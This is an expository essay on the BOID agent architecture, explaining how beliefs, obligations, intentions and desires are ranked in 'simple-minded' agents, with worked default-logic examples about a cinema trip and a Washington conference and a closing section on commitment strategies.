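# Simple-minded agents: when intentions override obligations and desires

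## What intentions add to beliefs, desires and obligations

An agent intends to go to the cinema and has an obligation to visit its mother. It goes to the cinema.

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) gives this example in a proposal for designing software agents, programs that observe their surroundings, decide what to do and act without a person directing each step. It calls an agent simple-minded, or stable, when its earlier intentions win every conflict with its obligations and desires. Such an agent visits its mother only if it reconsiders what to do or finds that it cannot get to the cinema. Despite the unflattering label, Broersen and colleagues think the agent is using its intentions for their proper purpose, which is to give behaviour some stability. Whether that justifies letting intentions win depends on what an intention is and why an agent that already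 has beliefs, desires and obligations should need intentions as well.

### The four attitudes

BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. A belief is what the agent takes to be true or to follow from what is true, including what it takes to be possible. Beliefs can conflict. In one example that Broersen and colleagues discuss, a parent has reason to think the porch light is off, because they asked their daughter to turn it off, and reason to think it is on, because it was on when they last looked.

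A desire is a motive that comes from inside the agent. Someone may want to smoke and also want to be healthy, and need not act on either desire. An obligation is a motive that comes from outside, such as a norm, a duty or a promise to somebody else. An office's ban on smoking is one example. An intention is a goal or plan that the agent has settled on. A traveller who intends to catch a plane may also feel like taking a nap, but has decided only to catch the plane. Broersen and colleagues use the term "prior intention" for an intention that an agent carries over from an earlier decision.

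These headings are broad, and the same act can fall under several of them. If the agent had promised a friend to come along to the film, it would also be obliged to go to the cinema. The example is interesting because the agent has no such obligation, so its duty to another person conflicts only with its own earlier decision.

In *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions* (1991), Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, who built some of the first agents with beliefs, desires and intentions, show how an intention forms from the other attitudes. Their example is Phil, a member of the House of Representatives who believes that he can stand for the House again, run for the Senate or retire. He does not take retirement seriously, so it is among the futures he believes possible but not among his goals. He assigns a value of 300 to winning a Senate seat, 200 to keeping his House seat and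 100 to running for the Senate and losing. He then combines these values with the odds of each outcome, which an opinion poll might help him estimate, and commits himself to the plan that comes out best. Each step removes branches from a tree of possible futures, and the branches that remain are his intentions.

### Obligations that an agent can break

A programmer who wants a program to respect a norm could remove the forbidden action. A speed limiter, for example, keeps a van under the limit without the van needing an explicit rule about speed. Broersen and colleagues offer this as the easy explanation of why computer systems usually contain no explicit norms: the program already models ideal behaviour, so it must never break a rule, just as it must never crash.

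*Simple-minded agents* follows earlier work by Frank Dignum in holding that an autonomous agent can violate its obligations. The agent may have a desire stronger than the duty, or an earlier intention that it will not reconsider, as in the cinema example. Two duties may also clash, as when honesty would be impolite, and the agent then has to drop one. If the designer had made both duties hard constraints, the agent would have no possible action in that last case.

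An agent should also keep representing an obligation after deciding against it, because that decision can create another obligation. Broersen and colleagues illustrate this with an example from earlier work on BDI agents. Al owes Bob one task and Chris another, and he cannot do both. He is also obliged to tell Bob if he does not intend to do Bob's task. The duty to tell Bob applies only once Al has decided not to do the task, so a program that could not represent a broken obligation could not derive this duty. The prospect of having to tell Bob can also affect Al's choice between the tasks. Bob's task may be trivial, but Al will look unreliable if he says nothing, and he ought to consider that before he chooses.

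### Why an intention is not just a strong desire

Many philosophers have hoped to explain intention using only belief and desire, but Michael Bratman (1987) rejects this reduction. On the reductive view, when a man raises his arm to signal for a cab, his intention is just his desire to signal and his belief that raising his arm will do it, causing the movement in the right way. Bratman instead treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which organise a person's activities over time and coordinate them with other people's. He begins with intentions about the future, where there is not yet any movement to explain.

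Part of Bratman's case is that people sometimes settle on one of several options that their beliefs and desires make equally attractive, and afterwards they have a plan and act on it. Another part is that intentions must be consistent in a way that desires need not be. In an example from *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984), a man wants to play basketball today and wants to finish a paper today, and he knows that he cannot do both. He can rationally have both desires, but it would be a mistake to intend both.

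Bratman distinguishes between weak and strong consistency of intentions. A person's intentions are weakly consistent if they would all fit into one plan without contradiction. They are strongly consistent, relative to the person's beliefs, if they would all fit into one plan that could succeed in a world where those beliefs are true. Other things being equal, a rational planner's intentions should be strongly consistent, because a plan that cannot work in the world as the planner believes it to be is useless for coordination.

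Bratman's video game example shows how much stricter strong consistency is than the requirements on ordinary goal-seeking. An ambidextrous player plays two games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a difficult target in each. The player knows that the machines are linked and will shut down if both shots are about to land, so nobody can hit both targets. Trying for both is still sensible because it improves the chance of hitting one, but intending to hit both would violate strong consistency. Since the player has the same attitude to both targets, Bratman concludes that the player intends to hit neither in particular, even though a successful shot would be intentional. On this account, a program could pursue two incompatible goals as a hedge without intending either.

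Bratman describes his 1984 argument against the reduction as indirect. He sets out a theory in which intentions are a distinct state, and the argument's strength depends on how plausible that theory is. Most of the theory describes how intentions affect later reasoning.

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives the example of intending to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. He must therefore find a way to get from his hotel to the airport. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he already plans to meet an old friend then, so he rules it out without comparing it with other options. He could take a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost. He still uses his desires and beliefs to choose, but only among options that fit his prior intentions.

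Intentions pose problems and rule out options. Lecture slides on practical reasoning by Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) add that agents also track the success of their intentions and tend to try again when an attempt fails. If the bus does not come, a traveller who intends to catch the flight looks for a cab, while one who would merely like to be home on Sunday might stay another night.

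Lists of the roles differ on this last item. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) lists the effect of plans on beliefs as the third role. Someone who plans to attend a meeting, for example, can normally reason on the assumption that she will be there. In a panel discussion published as *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency* (Georgeff, Pell and colleagues), Georgeff explains recovery from failure by goals. He says that people who miss a train can find another way because they know where they are and remember where they wanted to get to. Persistence after a failure may therefore be less specific to intentions than the other roles are.

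### Why settle anything in advance

An agent that could think instantly and without using any resources could wait until the moment of action to work out the best thing to do. Bratman gives two reasons why people don't live this way: deliberation takes time and other resources, and people need to coordinate their actions with those of others and with their own actions at other times.

The first argument for adding intentions, and the one that interested engineers in them, is that agents have limited computing power. Bratman and colleagues call an agent resource-bounded if it cannot perform arbitrarily large computations in constant time, which is true of every human and every robot. Thinking takes time, and the world changes in the meantime. The longer the agent thinks, the more likely it is that some change will undermine its starting assumptions.

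Rao and Georgeff's *BDI Agents* (1995) describes the problem in an air-traffic system under trial at Sydney airport. The system had to work out a landing order for arriving aircraft, but the wind and the state of the runway could change during the calculation, and again while the aircraft were flying to meet their landing times. A faster, rougher calculation reduces the risk of changes during the calculation but not during the flight. When conditions change during execution, classical decision theory prescribes a new calculation every time, while a conventional program carries on with its original plan. Recalculating uses up time that the system could spend acting, and the world may change again during each new calculation. Carrying on can leave the system pursuing a landing order that the wind has made impossible.

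Their solution is to store the currently chosen course of action as part of the system's state, and to reopen the choice only after changes that might matter. They call this stored choice an intention, and define it as the output of the most recent call to the function that selects actions. The definition is deflationary and omits most of what interests Bratman about the human case, but it shows why beliefs and desires alone would not be enough for such a system. Beliefs record how the world seems and desires record what would be good, but neither records what the system has already decided.

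The other reason for having intentions is coordination. Bratman's wife can plan to meet his flight because his plan to take it is reasonably firm. He relies on the plan too, since he has scheduled the meeting with his friend and his departure from the hotel around the flight. If he kept reconsidering when to fly, he would unsettle all of these arrangements.

A firm plan need not be detailed. Bratman and colleagues point out that agents cannot foresee much, so detailed plans for the far future are often wasted effort. A person can decide to buy a book and leave open which route to take to the shop and which card to use. The less detailed an intention is, the fewer other plans it rules out. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to pay for the book in cash, but not with a plan simply to buy it. Similarly, an intention to see the film this weekend would leave room for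 a visit to one's mother, unless it set the film for the same hour as the visit.

### The basic BDI cycle

A BDI agent is designed around beliefs, desires and intentions. Rao and Georgeff give its basic program as a loop. One turn of the loop, starting from observation, goes roughly as follows.

1. The agent takes in new events from its surroundings and updates its beliefs.
2. It generates options, the things it could now set about doing in response to those events.
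3. It deliberates over the options, selects some of them and adds these to its intentions, subject to requirements of compatibility.
4. If one of its intentions calls for an action now, it carries out the action.
5. It drops the desires and intentions that it has fulfilled and those that have become impossible, and begins again.

In this outline, an intention is removed only when it has succeeded or is impossible. Rao and Georgeff present the loop as an idealisation. It requires proofs that no computer could carry out in general, and it does not specify how to make the second and third steps fast enough for real time. Their working systems therefore simplify it by storing beliefs only about the current state of the world, drawing on a library of ready-made plans, and representing an intention as a stack of plans being executed.

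Seven years earlier, Bratman had brought the philosophical theory into agent design with David Israel and Martha Pollack, two researchers at SRI International. Their design, known as IRMA, assigns each role of a plan to a component. A means-end reasoner proposes ways to complete the agent's unfinished plans, and an opportunity analyser proposes options in response to changes in the environment. A filter then checks all these proposals against the agent's existing plans, and normally only those that fit go on to deliberation. The filter is only useful if it takes much less computation than deliberation, so the three researchers accept that it may be crude, and sometimes let through an option that conflicts with a plan or block one that does not.

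Not every BDI agent works like this. In her part of the panel discussion by Georgeff and colleagues, Pollack distinguishes the general practice of building agents with beliefs, desires and intentions from what she calls Bratman's Claim, which is that rational agents tend to focus on their existing intentions and bypass full consideration of conflicting options. A designer can build BDI agents without accepting that claim. An agent that dropped its plans whenever it had a new desire would still have beliefs, desires and intentions, though its intentions would save it very little thinking.

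Suppose that an agent of the 1988 design has decided to go to the cinema, and the option of visiting its mother at the same hour comes up. The visit fails the filter, so the agent never compares it with the film unless some special condition overrides the filter. The design has no separate place for obligations, so nothing in the agent's state marks the visit as something owed to another person. Rao and Georgeff acknowledged that sociologists and some researchers on distributed artificial intelligence doubted whether beliefs, desires and intentions were enough. They defended the three as necessary but did not claim that they were adequate. Broersen and colleagues add obligations as a separate component and settle conflicts by an order of priority among the four. The goals that their agent selects in one round of the loop become its prior intentions in the next, and a new obligation has to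 compete with those intentions.

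## The simple-minded agent as an order of priority

Broersen and colleagues classify agents by which attitudes override which. They write each type as a string of four letters with the strongest attitude first, so in a BIOD agent beliefs override intentions, intentions override obligations, and obligations override desires. One attitude overrides another if the agent applies it first and then rejects anything from the weaker attitude that would contradict the result.

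The four letters can be ordered in 24 ways, six of which begin with B. Broersen and colleagues call agents with these six orders realistic and set the other eighteen aside. An agent is simple-minded if its order is BIOD or BIDO, meaning that its beliefs override its prior intentions, which override both its obligations and its desires.

Putting beliefs first rules out agents that ignore the world. Broersen and colleagues take an example from the logician Richmond Thomason, whose work on beliefs and desires they extend. Someone would like a long vacation but cannot get the time off work needed to take it. An agent that applies its beliefs first concludes that there will be no vacation, while an agent that starts from the desire expects a vacation despite having no time off, which is wishful thinking. Broersen and colleagues think the same argument applies to obligations. When a belief conflicts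 with a prior intention, the environment has changed so that the agent can no longer carry out the intended act, and the agent retracts the intention and anything it had derived from it.

| Order | What a prior intention overrides | Duty or wish first? | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOD | obligations and desires | duty | simple-minded, social |
| BIDO | obligations and desires | wish | simple-minded, selfish |
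| BOID | desires only | duty | social |
| BODI | neither | duty | social, open-minded |
| BDIO | obligations only | wish | selfish |
| BDOI | neither | wish | selfish, open-minded |

Broersen and colleagues call an agent selfish when its desires override its obligations, but they list only BDIO and BDOI as selfish. BIDO also meets this condition, and later in the same paper they call it "selfish simple-minded", so the table labels it selfish too.

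"Social" and "selfish" describe only how an agent ranks duties against wishes. The word "social" is therefore misleading for a BIOD agent, which ranks its duties above its wishes but below its plans. If it intends to go to the cinema and ought to visit its mother, it goes to the cinema. It is social in the sense that, if it had no plans, it would visit her even if it would rather stay at home. *Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents* (Kakas, Mancarella and colleagues, 2014) explains "social" in the same way when comparing BOID with its own model of agents, which is built around knowledge, goals and plans. Agents in that model also give up an intended action that has become impossible, and make a new plan if there is time.

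### Conflicts that involve an intention

Broersen and colleagues count fifteen kinds of conflict: four within a single attitude, six between two attitudes, four among three, and one among all four. Three of the two-way conflicts involve an intention.

- **Obligation against intention (OI).** Someone ought to see their mother-in-law this weekend but already plans to go to a conference, and cannot do both. A simple-minded agent goes to the conference.
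- **Intention against desire (ID).** A simple-minded traveller who would like a nap still catches the plane.
- **Belief against intention (BI).** Someone plans to see their mother-in-law this weekend, but their car has broken down and they find that they cannot get there. A simple-minded agent gives up the visit.

The visit to the mother-in-law is a duty in the OI case and a plan in the BI case, and a simple-minded agent treats a plan very differently from a duty. If the agent had already planned the visit when the conference invitation arrived, it would decline the invitation because it had settled on the visit first, however much it wanted or ought to attend the conference.

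Ranking every intention above every obligation looks alarming in some cases. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022), in *BOID*, adapt an example from the philosopher John Horty in which an agent who has promised to meet a friend for lunch comes across a drowning child on the way. They treat both the lunch and the rescue as obligations. A designer can give the rescue a higher priority, although they point out that this leaves the reasoning behind the priority implicit. But if the agent has also settled on the lunch, the lunch is a prior intention, and a strictly simple-minded agent would walk past the child unless something made it reconsider.

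A designer can also divide each attitude into smaller groups and rank those instead of whole attitudes. *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) allows for an agent that prefers some of its obligations to some of its desires and has the opposite preference for others. Obligations in emergencies could then rank above intentions, and ordinary duties below them. Such an agent would be simple-minded about visits to relatives but not about drowning children, so it would fall outside the exact definition.

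### Single-minded, simple-minded and stable

The names of these types vary between papers, and even within the paper that introduced them. Broersen and colleagues call an agent whose intentions override its desires and obligations "single-minded or stable" in their introduction, but "simple-minded or stable" in the section that defines the type. The first wording is probably a slip, and it is confusing because "single-minded" already had a different meaning in research on BDI agents. Dastani and van der Torre give Rao and Georgeff's definition, in which a single-minded agent maintains a commitment until it believes that it has fulfilled the commitment or no longer believes that it ever can. That definition concerns when a commitment ends, whereas simple-mindedness concerns which attitude prevails when two conflict. "Open-minded" also has two meanings. Rao and Georgeff use it for another rule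 about when commitments end, while Broersen and colleagues use it for agents whose obligations and desires both override their intentions.

"Stable" does not have a fixed meaning either. Dastani and van der Torre call an agent stable if its intentions override its desires, whether or not they also override its obligations. By this definition, BOID, BIOD and BIDO agents are all stable. But a BOID agent drops its plan to see a film as soon as it has a duty to be elsewhere, and Broersen and colleagues introduced the label to exclude exactly this behaviour. *Goal Generation in the BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani, Hulstijn and van der Torre, 2002) deals with this by separating stability against obligations from stability against desires. A simple-minded agent is stable against both, a BOID agent only against desires, and a BDIO agent only against obligations. *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions,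 and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre, 2005) returns to using "stable" broadly, for agents whose intentions override both desires and obligations.

That 2005 article also uses the term "simple-minded output" for the most basic operation in input/output logic. This term has nothing to do with intentions, since input/output logic is a theory of how rules turn inputs into outputs.

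An agent whose intentions override its beliefs is called over-committed. It differs from a simple-minded agent in how it responds when a plan becomes impossible. A simple-minded agent that finds the cinema closed gives up on seeing the film, while an over-committed agent keeps it as a goal.

### Default rules

A BOID agent stores each attitude as a set of rules of the form a → b. If the agent has already derived a, and b would not contradict anything it has derived, it may add b. How to read a rule depends on which attitude it belongs to. As a belief, "rain → wet streets" means the streets are normally wet when it rains. As an obligation, "no visit → phone" means an agent that does not visit ought to phone. A rule with no condition has "true" on the left, so an agent that simply intends to go to the cinema has the intention rule "true → cinema".

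Logicians call these default rules. Unlike the conditionals of ordinary deductive logic, they tolerate exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) gives the usual example of a bird called Tweety. Birds usually fly, so someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird infers that Tweety flies. If they then learn that Tweety is a penguin, they withdraw that conclusion but still believe that birds usually fly. In deductive logic, a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added.

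An agent that can break its obligations needs this kind of tolerance. If a designer wrote "the agent visits its mother" as a fact about what the agent does, going to the cinema instead would produce a contradiction, and deductive logic lets the agent derive anything from a contradiction. If the designer writes the obligation as a default rule instead, it adds no goal on an evening when the agent has derived that it is not visiting. The rule stays among the agent's obligations and can apply again the next day.

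### How the agent builds an extension

The agent uses its rules to build an extension, a consistent set of conclusions that serves as a candidate set of goals. Each rule has a number that gives its priority. Broersen and colleagues apply the rule with the lowest number first, while Dastani and van der Torre apply the rule with the highest number first. The procedure below uses Dastani and van der Torre's 2002 convention because it is easier to follow when higher numbers mean higher priority.

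1. Start with the observations. Nothing can override these.
2. Find the rules that can add something. A rule qualifies if its condition follows from the conclusions so far, its own conclusion does not yet follow, and the negation of its conclusion does not follow either.
3. Of the rules that qualify, apply the one with the highest number and add its conclusion to the set.
4. Return to step 2. When no rule qualifies, the set is an extension.

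In symbols, let E be the set of conclusions so far, and let Th(E) be everything that follows from E by ordinary logic. Dastani and van der Torre call a rule a → b strictly applicable to E if a is in Th(E) and neither b nor ¬b is in Th(E), where ¬b means "not b". The priority function ρ (rho) assigns a number to each rule. An agent is simple-minded if, for every belief rule r_b, intention rule r_i, obligation rule r_o and desire rule r_d,

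ρ(r_b) > ρ(r_i) > ρ(r_o) and ρ(r_i) > ρ(r_d).

The formula leaves the order between r_o and r_d open. BIOD and BIDO are the two ways of completing it.

The procedure depends on the requirement that b must not already follow. Broersen and colleagues left this requirement out of their 2001 definition, where a rule is applicable if its condition holds and its conclusion causes no contradiction. Read literally, that definition would let the top rule qualify again after the agent had applied it, so the agent would apply the same rule forever and never get to the others. The 2002 definition removes the problem by including the requirement.

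Step 4 gives priority its effect. After adding a goal, the agent returns to its beliefs, which rank highest, and works out what the goal implies before it considers another motive. It adds the film, infers that it will not be visiting, and then finds that the obligation to visit no longer qualifies, without ever comparing the two and judging the film to be better. This procedure resembles the filter in Bratman, Israel and Pollack's design. Unlike that filter, BOID identifies what it removes as an obligation, and other rules can respond when the agent does not meet it.

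The order of priority is also the order in which the agent works. In both versions of the procedure, an agent that runs out of computing resources before it finishes uses whatever it has derived. A BIOD agent that stopped early would tend to have its intentions in place but lack some of its obligations and most of its desires. The agent could therefore miss even an obligation compatible with its intentions, because it ran out of resources first.

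If two qualifying rules have the same number, the agent builds a separate extension with each. Dastani and van der Torre describe an agent that intends to smoke, but also intends not to smoke if it is in a non-smoking area, and believes it is in one. If the intention not to smoke ranks higher, there is only one extension, and the agent does not smoke in it. If the two intentions rank equally, there are two extensions, and the agent smokes in one of them. Whether the agent is simple-minded makes no difference in this example, because both conflicting rules are intentions.

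### The cinema example worked through

Broersen and colleagues give the cinema case in a single sentence, with one intention and one obligation. The version here adds a desire to stay at home and a duty to phone that arises only if the agent does not visit. The agent has the following rules.

- Intention: true → cinema
- Obligations: true → visit; ¬visit → phone
- Desire: true → home
- Beliefs: cinema → ¬visit; cinema → ¬home; visit → ¬cinema; visit → ¬home; home → ¬cinema; home → ¬visit

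The six belief rules make each way of spending the evening exclude the other two, but phoning is compatible with all three. The duty to phone works like Al's duty to tell Bob that he will not do Bob's task.

Take a BIOD agent with no observations. It begins with its beliefs, but each belief rule has a condition that the agent has not derived, so none of them qualifies. It goes on to its intentions and adds "cinema". Back at the beliefs, it infers "¬visit" and "¬home". It has no more intentions to apply, so it turns to its obligations. The rule "true → visit" does not qualify, because the agent has already derived "¬visit". The rule "¬visit → phone" does qualify, and the agent adds "phone". Its desire to stay at home contradicts "¬home", so that rule adds nothing. The extension is

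{cinema, ¬visit, ¬home, phone}.

The agent goes to the film and phones its mother. A BIDO agent reaches the same extension, because its desire to stay at home and its duty to visit both fail, and the phone call conflicts with nothing.

A BOID agent applies its obligations before its intentions. It adds "visit" and infers "¬cinema" and "¬home", which block both the intention and the desire. The duty to phone never arises. A BDIO agent adds "home" first, infers "¬cinema" and "¬visit", and phones.

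Now suppose the cinema is closed. The agent observes "closed" and has one more belief rule, "closed → ¬cinema". The BIOD agent applies this rule first, so it can no longer apply its intention rule, "true → cinema". It moves on to its obligations, adds "visit", and infers "¬home". The BIDO agent can't apply the intention rule either, but it turns to its desires next. It adds "home", infers "¬visit", and ends up phoning.

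| Order | Cinema open | Cinema closed |
|---|---|---|
| BIOD | cinema, phone | visit |
| BIDO | cinema, phone | home, phone |
| BOID | visit | visit |
| BODI | visit | visit |
| BDIO | home, phone | home, phone |
| BDOI | home, phone | home, phone |

Only the simple-minded agents change their behaviour when the cinema closes, because only they were going there. While it is open, the social one and the selfish one behave identically, since both go to the film and both phone. They behave differently only when they have no workable intention for the evening.

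The table also does not show the difference between BOID and BODI, or between BDIO and BDOI. Each activity excludes the other two, so the first motive the agent applies determines what it does that evening, and the order of the remaining motives does not matter. If the agent had no duty to visit, a BOID agent would go to the cinema as it intended, while a BODI agent would stay at home because it wants to.

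An over-committed agent, with the order IBOD, would keep the film as its goal even though the cinema was closed, and would phone its mother to say that it was not coming. It would add "cinema" before applying any beliefs, so it could not then apply the rule "closed → ¬cinema", which would contradict that conclusion. But even this agent cannot override an observation. If it observed "¬cinema" directly instead of inferring it from "closed", it too would give up the film.

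A simple-minded agent with no ranking between duties and wishes would behave like the others when the cinema is open, since neither the duty to visit nor the wish to stay at home can add anything. When the cinema is closed, the two rules would tie and the agent would have two extensions, one with the visit and one with an evening at home and a phone call. Broersen and colleagues add a component that selects one extension in such cases. They list several methods, including choosing at random and preferring maximal or minimal extensions, and admit that all of them have drawbacks. Choosing the extension with the most conclusions, for example, could go wrong here, since the agent would stay at home because breaking the duty to visit adds a phone call.

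### Why each exclusion needs two rules

The three activities need six belief rules because default rules work in only one direction. In ordinary logic, "cinema → ¬visit" and "visit → ¬cinema" are contrapositives and therefore equivalent, so one rule would be enough for each pair of activities. But an agent with the default rule "visit → ¬cinema" can use it only after deriving "visit". If the agent derives "cinema" instead, it cannot use that rule to conclude "¬visit".

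Delete "cinema → ¬visit" from the BIOD agent's beliefs and leave everything else as it was, with the cinema open. The agent adds "cinema" and infers "¬home". Nothing now tells it that it will not be visiting, so the obligation "true → visit" qualifies and the agent adds "visit". The remaining rule, "visit → ¬cinema", would contradict "cinema", so the agent cannot apply it. The extension is

{cinema, ¬home, visit}.

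The agent now has two goals for the evening, and it has every reason to think they are incompatible. The set is still formally consistent because it contains neither "¬cinema" nor "¬visit". The component that turns goals into actions would presumably fail to find a plan. Broersen and colleagues let the agent try its next-best extension when that happens, but here each rule has its own number, so there is only one extension.

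This is a known problem with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls greedy procedures, which always apply the highest-ranking available rule first. It arises when a high-ranking rule can apply only after a low-ranking one has. In the cinema case, the obligation ranks lowest, the intention ranks above it, and the belief "visit → ¬cinema" ranks highest but cannot apply until the obligation has added "visit". By then a greedy agent has already adopted the intention, so the belief is too late to block it.

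Logicians disagree about what should follow from rules with this structure. The encyclopedia reports that Gerhard Brewka and Thomas Eiter argue against the greedy answer and would apply the lowest-ranking rule together with the highest-ranking one. In the cinema example, the agent would then visit its mother and not go to the film, so an obligation would defeat an intention in an agent whose intentions are supposed to rank higher. James Delgrande and Torsten Schaub argue instead that rules like these are incoherent. Horty disputes this. He gives a consistent reading of the rules as conditional commands and favours the same conclusions as Brewka and Eiter.

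Delgrande and Schaub's diagnosis seems the most useful for the cinema example, because the designer described only half of an incompatibility. Once the agent has both rules, it infers "¬visit" as soon as it adds "cinema", and the puzzle does not arise. Broersen and colleagues allow any logical formula among the observations, so a designer could more briefly state, as a fact that nothing can override, that the agent cannot both go to the cinema and visit. Ordinary logic would then supply the inference in both directions. Pandžić and colleagues similarly put such incompatibilities into the background language. Dastani and van der Torre restrict extensions to simple statements and their negations, so their version of the procedure needs separate rules.

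Making all default rules reversible would allow some bad inferences. For example, most adults can drive, but it does not follow that most people who cannot drive are children. Crupi, Dalmonte and Iacona (2024), in *Non-Monotonicity and Contraposition*, develop a logic of defeasible reasoning that takes contraposition as a basic principle, which they say most existing theories do not. Caminada, in *On the Issue of Contraposition of Defeasible Rules*, argues that whether such rules should contrapose depends on the kind of reasoning. He distinguishes epistemic reasoning, which is about what is the case, from constitutive reasoning, in which applying a rule helps to make something the case, as with legal rules.

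The lack of contraposition can also weaken an obligation in an agent that is not simple-minded. In one of the three-way conflicts that Broersen and colleagues list, a person ought to be in a smoking area if they smoke, intends to smoke, and knows that this is a non-smoking area. A BOID agent smokes there anyway, even though it ranks obligations above intentions. The obligation is the rule "smoke → smoking area", which does not apply when the agent processes its obligations because the agent has not yet derived "smoke". The agent then processes its intentions and adds "smoke". The obligation's condition now holds, but its conclusion contradicts the agent's knowledge that it is in a non-smoking area. To prevent the agent from smoking there, the designer would have to add the contrapositive, "no smoking area → ¬smoke", as a separate obligation.

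The four-letter order determines whether an intention defeats an obligation only for a given set of rules, and those rules have to express the conflict in a form that the procedure can detect.

### Obligations that shape an intention

In the cinema example, the main obligation and the intention exclude each other, but many obligations concern only how an agent carries out its plan. Dastani and van der Torre give the example of an agent that intends to go to a conference in Washington. If it goes, it ought to take a cheap room and would like to stay close to the conference site. It believes that no cheap rooms are close to the site. The rules, with priorities for a BIOD agent, are as follows.

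| Priority | Attitude | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | belief | Washington and cheap room → ¬close |
| 4 | belief | Washington and close → ¬cheap room |
| 3 | intention | true → Washington |
| 2 | obligation | Washington → cheap room |
| 1 | desire | Washington → close |

The numbers in the table give the order BIOD, which is how Dastani and van der Torre treat the agent in their discussion. The numbers they print give BDOI instead, with the desire above the obligation and the intention at the bottom.

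The agent first adds "Washington". Neither belief rule qualifies yet, because each also requires a fact about the room. There are no other intentions, so the agent applies the obligation and adds "cheap room". It returns to its beliefs and infers "¬close", and then the desire can add nothing. The extension is

{Washington, cheap room, ¬close}.

A BIDO agent would apply the desire before the obligation, so it would book an expensive room near the site and break the obligation about the cost.

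The BIOD agent goes to Washington because it already intended to, and takes a cheap room because it ought to. Its intention limits which obligations can apply, but the obligation to take a cheap room is compatible with the trip, so it applies. A simple-minded agent can therefore still act on its obligations, but it won't drop an intention to meet one.

The position of the intention makes no difference in this example. A BOID agent considers its obligations first, but the obligation to take a cheap room depends on the trip, so the agent must add "Washington" before the obligation can apply. It then takes the cheap room, as the BIOD agent does. All six realistic agents go to Washington, and which room they take depends only on whether they rank the obligation above the desire.

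How the designer words the obligation therefore matters. Suppose the agent had a general duty to keep spending low and believed that any trip to Washington would be expensive. The duty would then conflict with the planned trip, and a simple-minded agent would break it. An employer who wanted to limit such an agent's travel spending would do better to give it rules about what kind of room to book than a general duty to save money, because the agent would follow rules about how to carry out its plans but ignore a rule that conflicts with them.

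The outcome also depends on how much the agent has already decided. If it had decided on a particular hotel next to the conference site, and not only on the trip, the location would be part of its prior intentions. Those intentions would then conflict with the obligation to take a cheap room and override it, even in a BIOD agent.

Intentions can become more detailed as the agent runs, because the goals it selects in one round become its prior intentions in the next. The BIOD agent would begin the next round intending to take a cheap room, and the BIDO agent intending to stay near the site. Suppose the BIDO agent's employer now announces a stricter duty to save money on hotels. The wish to be near the site overrode an obligation in the previous round because this agent ranks desires above obligations, but it now overrides the stricter duty because it has become a prior intention. It would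 do so even if the designer had meanwhile changed the agent's order from BIDO to BIOD.

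## How long an intention lasts: blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

An agent decides at six o'clock to see a film at eight. At half past six it learns that it ought to visit its mother that evening. A simple-minded agent ranks intentions above obligations, so it chooses the film. But the ranking only covers attitudes the agent has at the time, and the agent won't get to the cinema unless it still has the intention at eight. How long it keeps the intention depends on its commitment strategy, a rule about which events release an agent from an intention.

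An intention can take priority in every conflict and still not last. Suppose the designer gave this agent the order BIOD, so that its intentions override its obligations, but made every intention expire after an hour. At half past six, its intention to see the film overrides its obligation to visit its mother. At seven the intention expires. The next time the agent works out its goals, it has no intention that could block the obligation, so it visits its mother.

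An agent can also keep an intention that an obligation has overridden. Suppose another agent has the order BOID, so that its obligations override its intentions, and it keeps each intention until it believes that it has carried it out or no longer can. It intends to see a film that runs from Monday to Friday. On Monday it has a duty to visit its mother, so it visits her. It has not seen the film but still can, so it keeps the intention. On Tuesday it has no such duty, and it goes to the cinema without having to decide again. Khan and Lespérance design similar agents in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*. When a lower-priority goal becomes inconsistent with the agent's other goals and its knowledge, the agent makes that goal inactive instead of dropping it permanently.

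### Persistent goals

In 1990 Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, analysed intention as a choice combined with conditions under which the agent can drop it. The central notion is a persistent goal. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give a slightly different version of the definition, in which x is the agent, p is what it wants to bring about, and q is an optional escape condition:

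PGOAL(x, p, q) = BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ UNTIL( BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q), GOAL(x, ◇p) )

Here ◇p means that p is true at some point from now on, and □¬p means that p is never true from now on. If p is "the agent has seen the film" and there is no escape condition, the three clauses mean the following.

1. The agent believes that it has not seen the film.
2. It has the goal of having seen the film at some point. Goals are more restricted than desires, because they must be consistent with one another and with what the agent believes.
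3. It keeps this goal until it believes that it has seen the film or believes that it never will.

The third clause makes the goal persistent. Formally, the agent can lack the goal at a future point only if it has one of the listed beliefs at or before that point. This prevents the agent from dropping the goal early but does not by itself make the agent drop it later. When the agent believes that it will never see the film, the consistency requirement makes it drop the goal. When it believes that it has seen the film, the first clause fails, so the goal is no longer persistent.

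An intention to do something is a persistent goal of having done it while believing throughout that one was doing it. If an agent intends to see a film but sits through it believing the cinema is a lecture hall, the agent has not carried out that intention. If it had the intention only as a means to having seen the film, it could still drop the intention once it discovered what had happened.

Levesque and colleagues call an agent "fanatically" committed if it has no escape condition. Such an agent keeps its goal of seeing the film even if the ticket price triples, every review is terrible, or the friend who suggested the film loses interest. It also keeps the goal when it learns it ought to visit its mother. It can break that duty, so the duty alone gives it no reason to believe it will never see the film.

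### The escape condition

A relativized goal is a persistent goal with the extra condition q, and the agent may drop it on coming to believe that q is false. Levesque and colleagues describe q as a reason for keeping the goal, and they mostly use it to link a goal to a further goal that it serves. If the agent wants to see the film only in order to spend an evening with a friend, its commitment is

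PGOAL(x, film, GOAL(x, evening with friend)).

Suppose the friend moves abroad. The agent comes to believe that the evening will never happen, so it drops that goal. Because it is aware of its own goals, it then believes that q is false and can drop the film as well.

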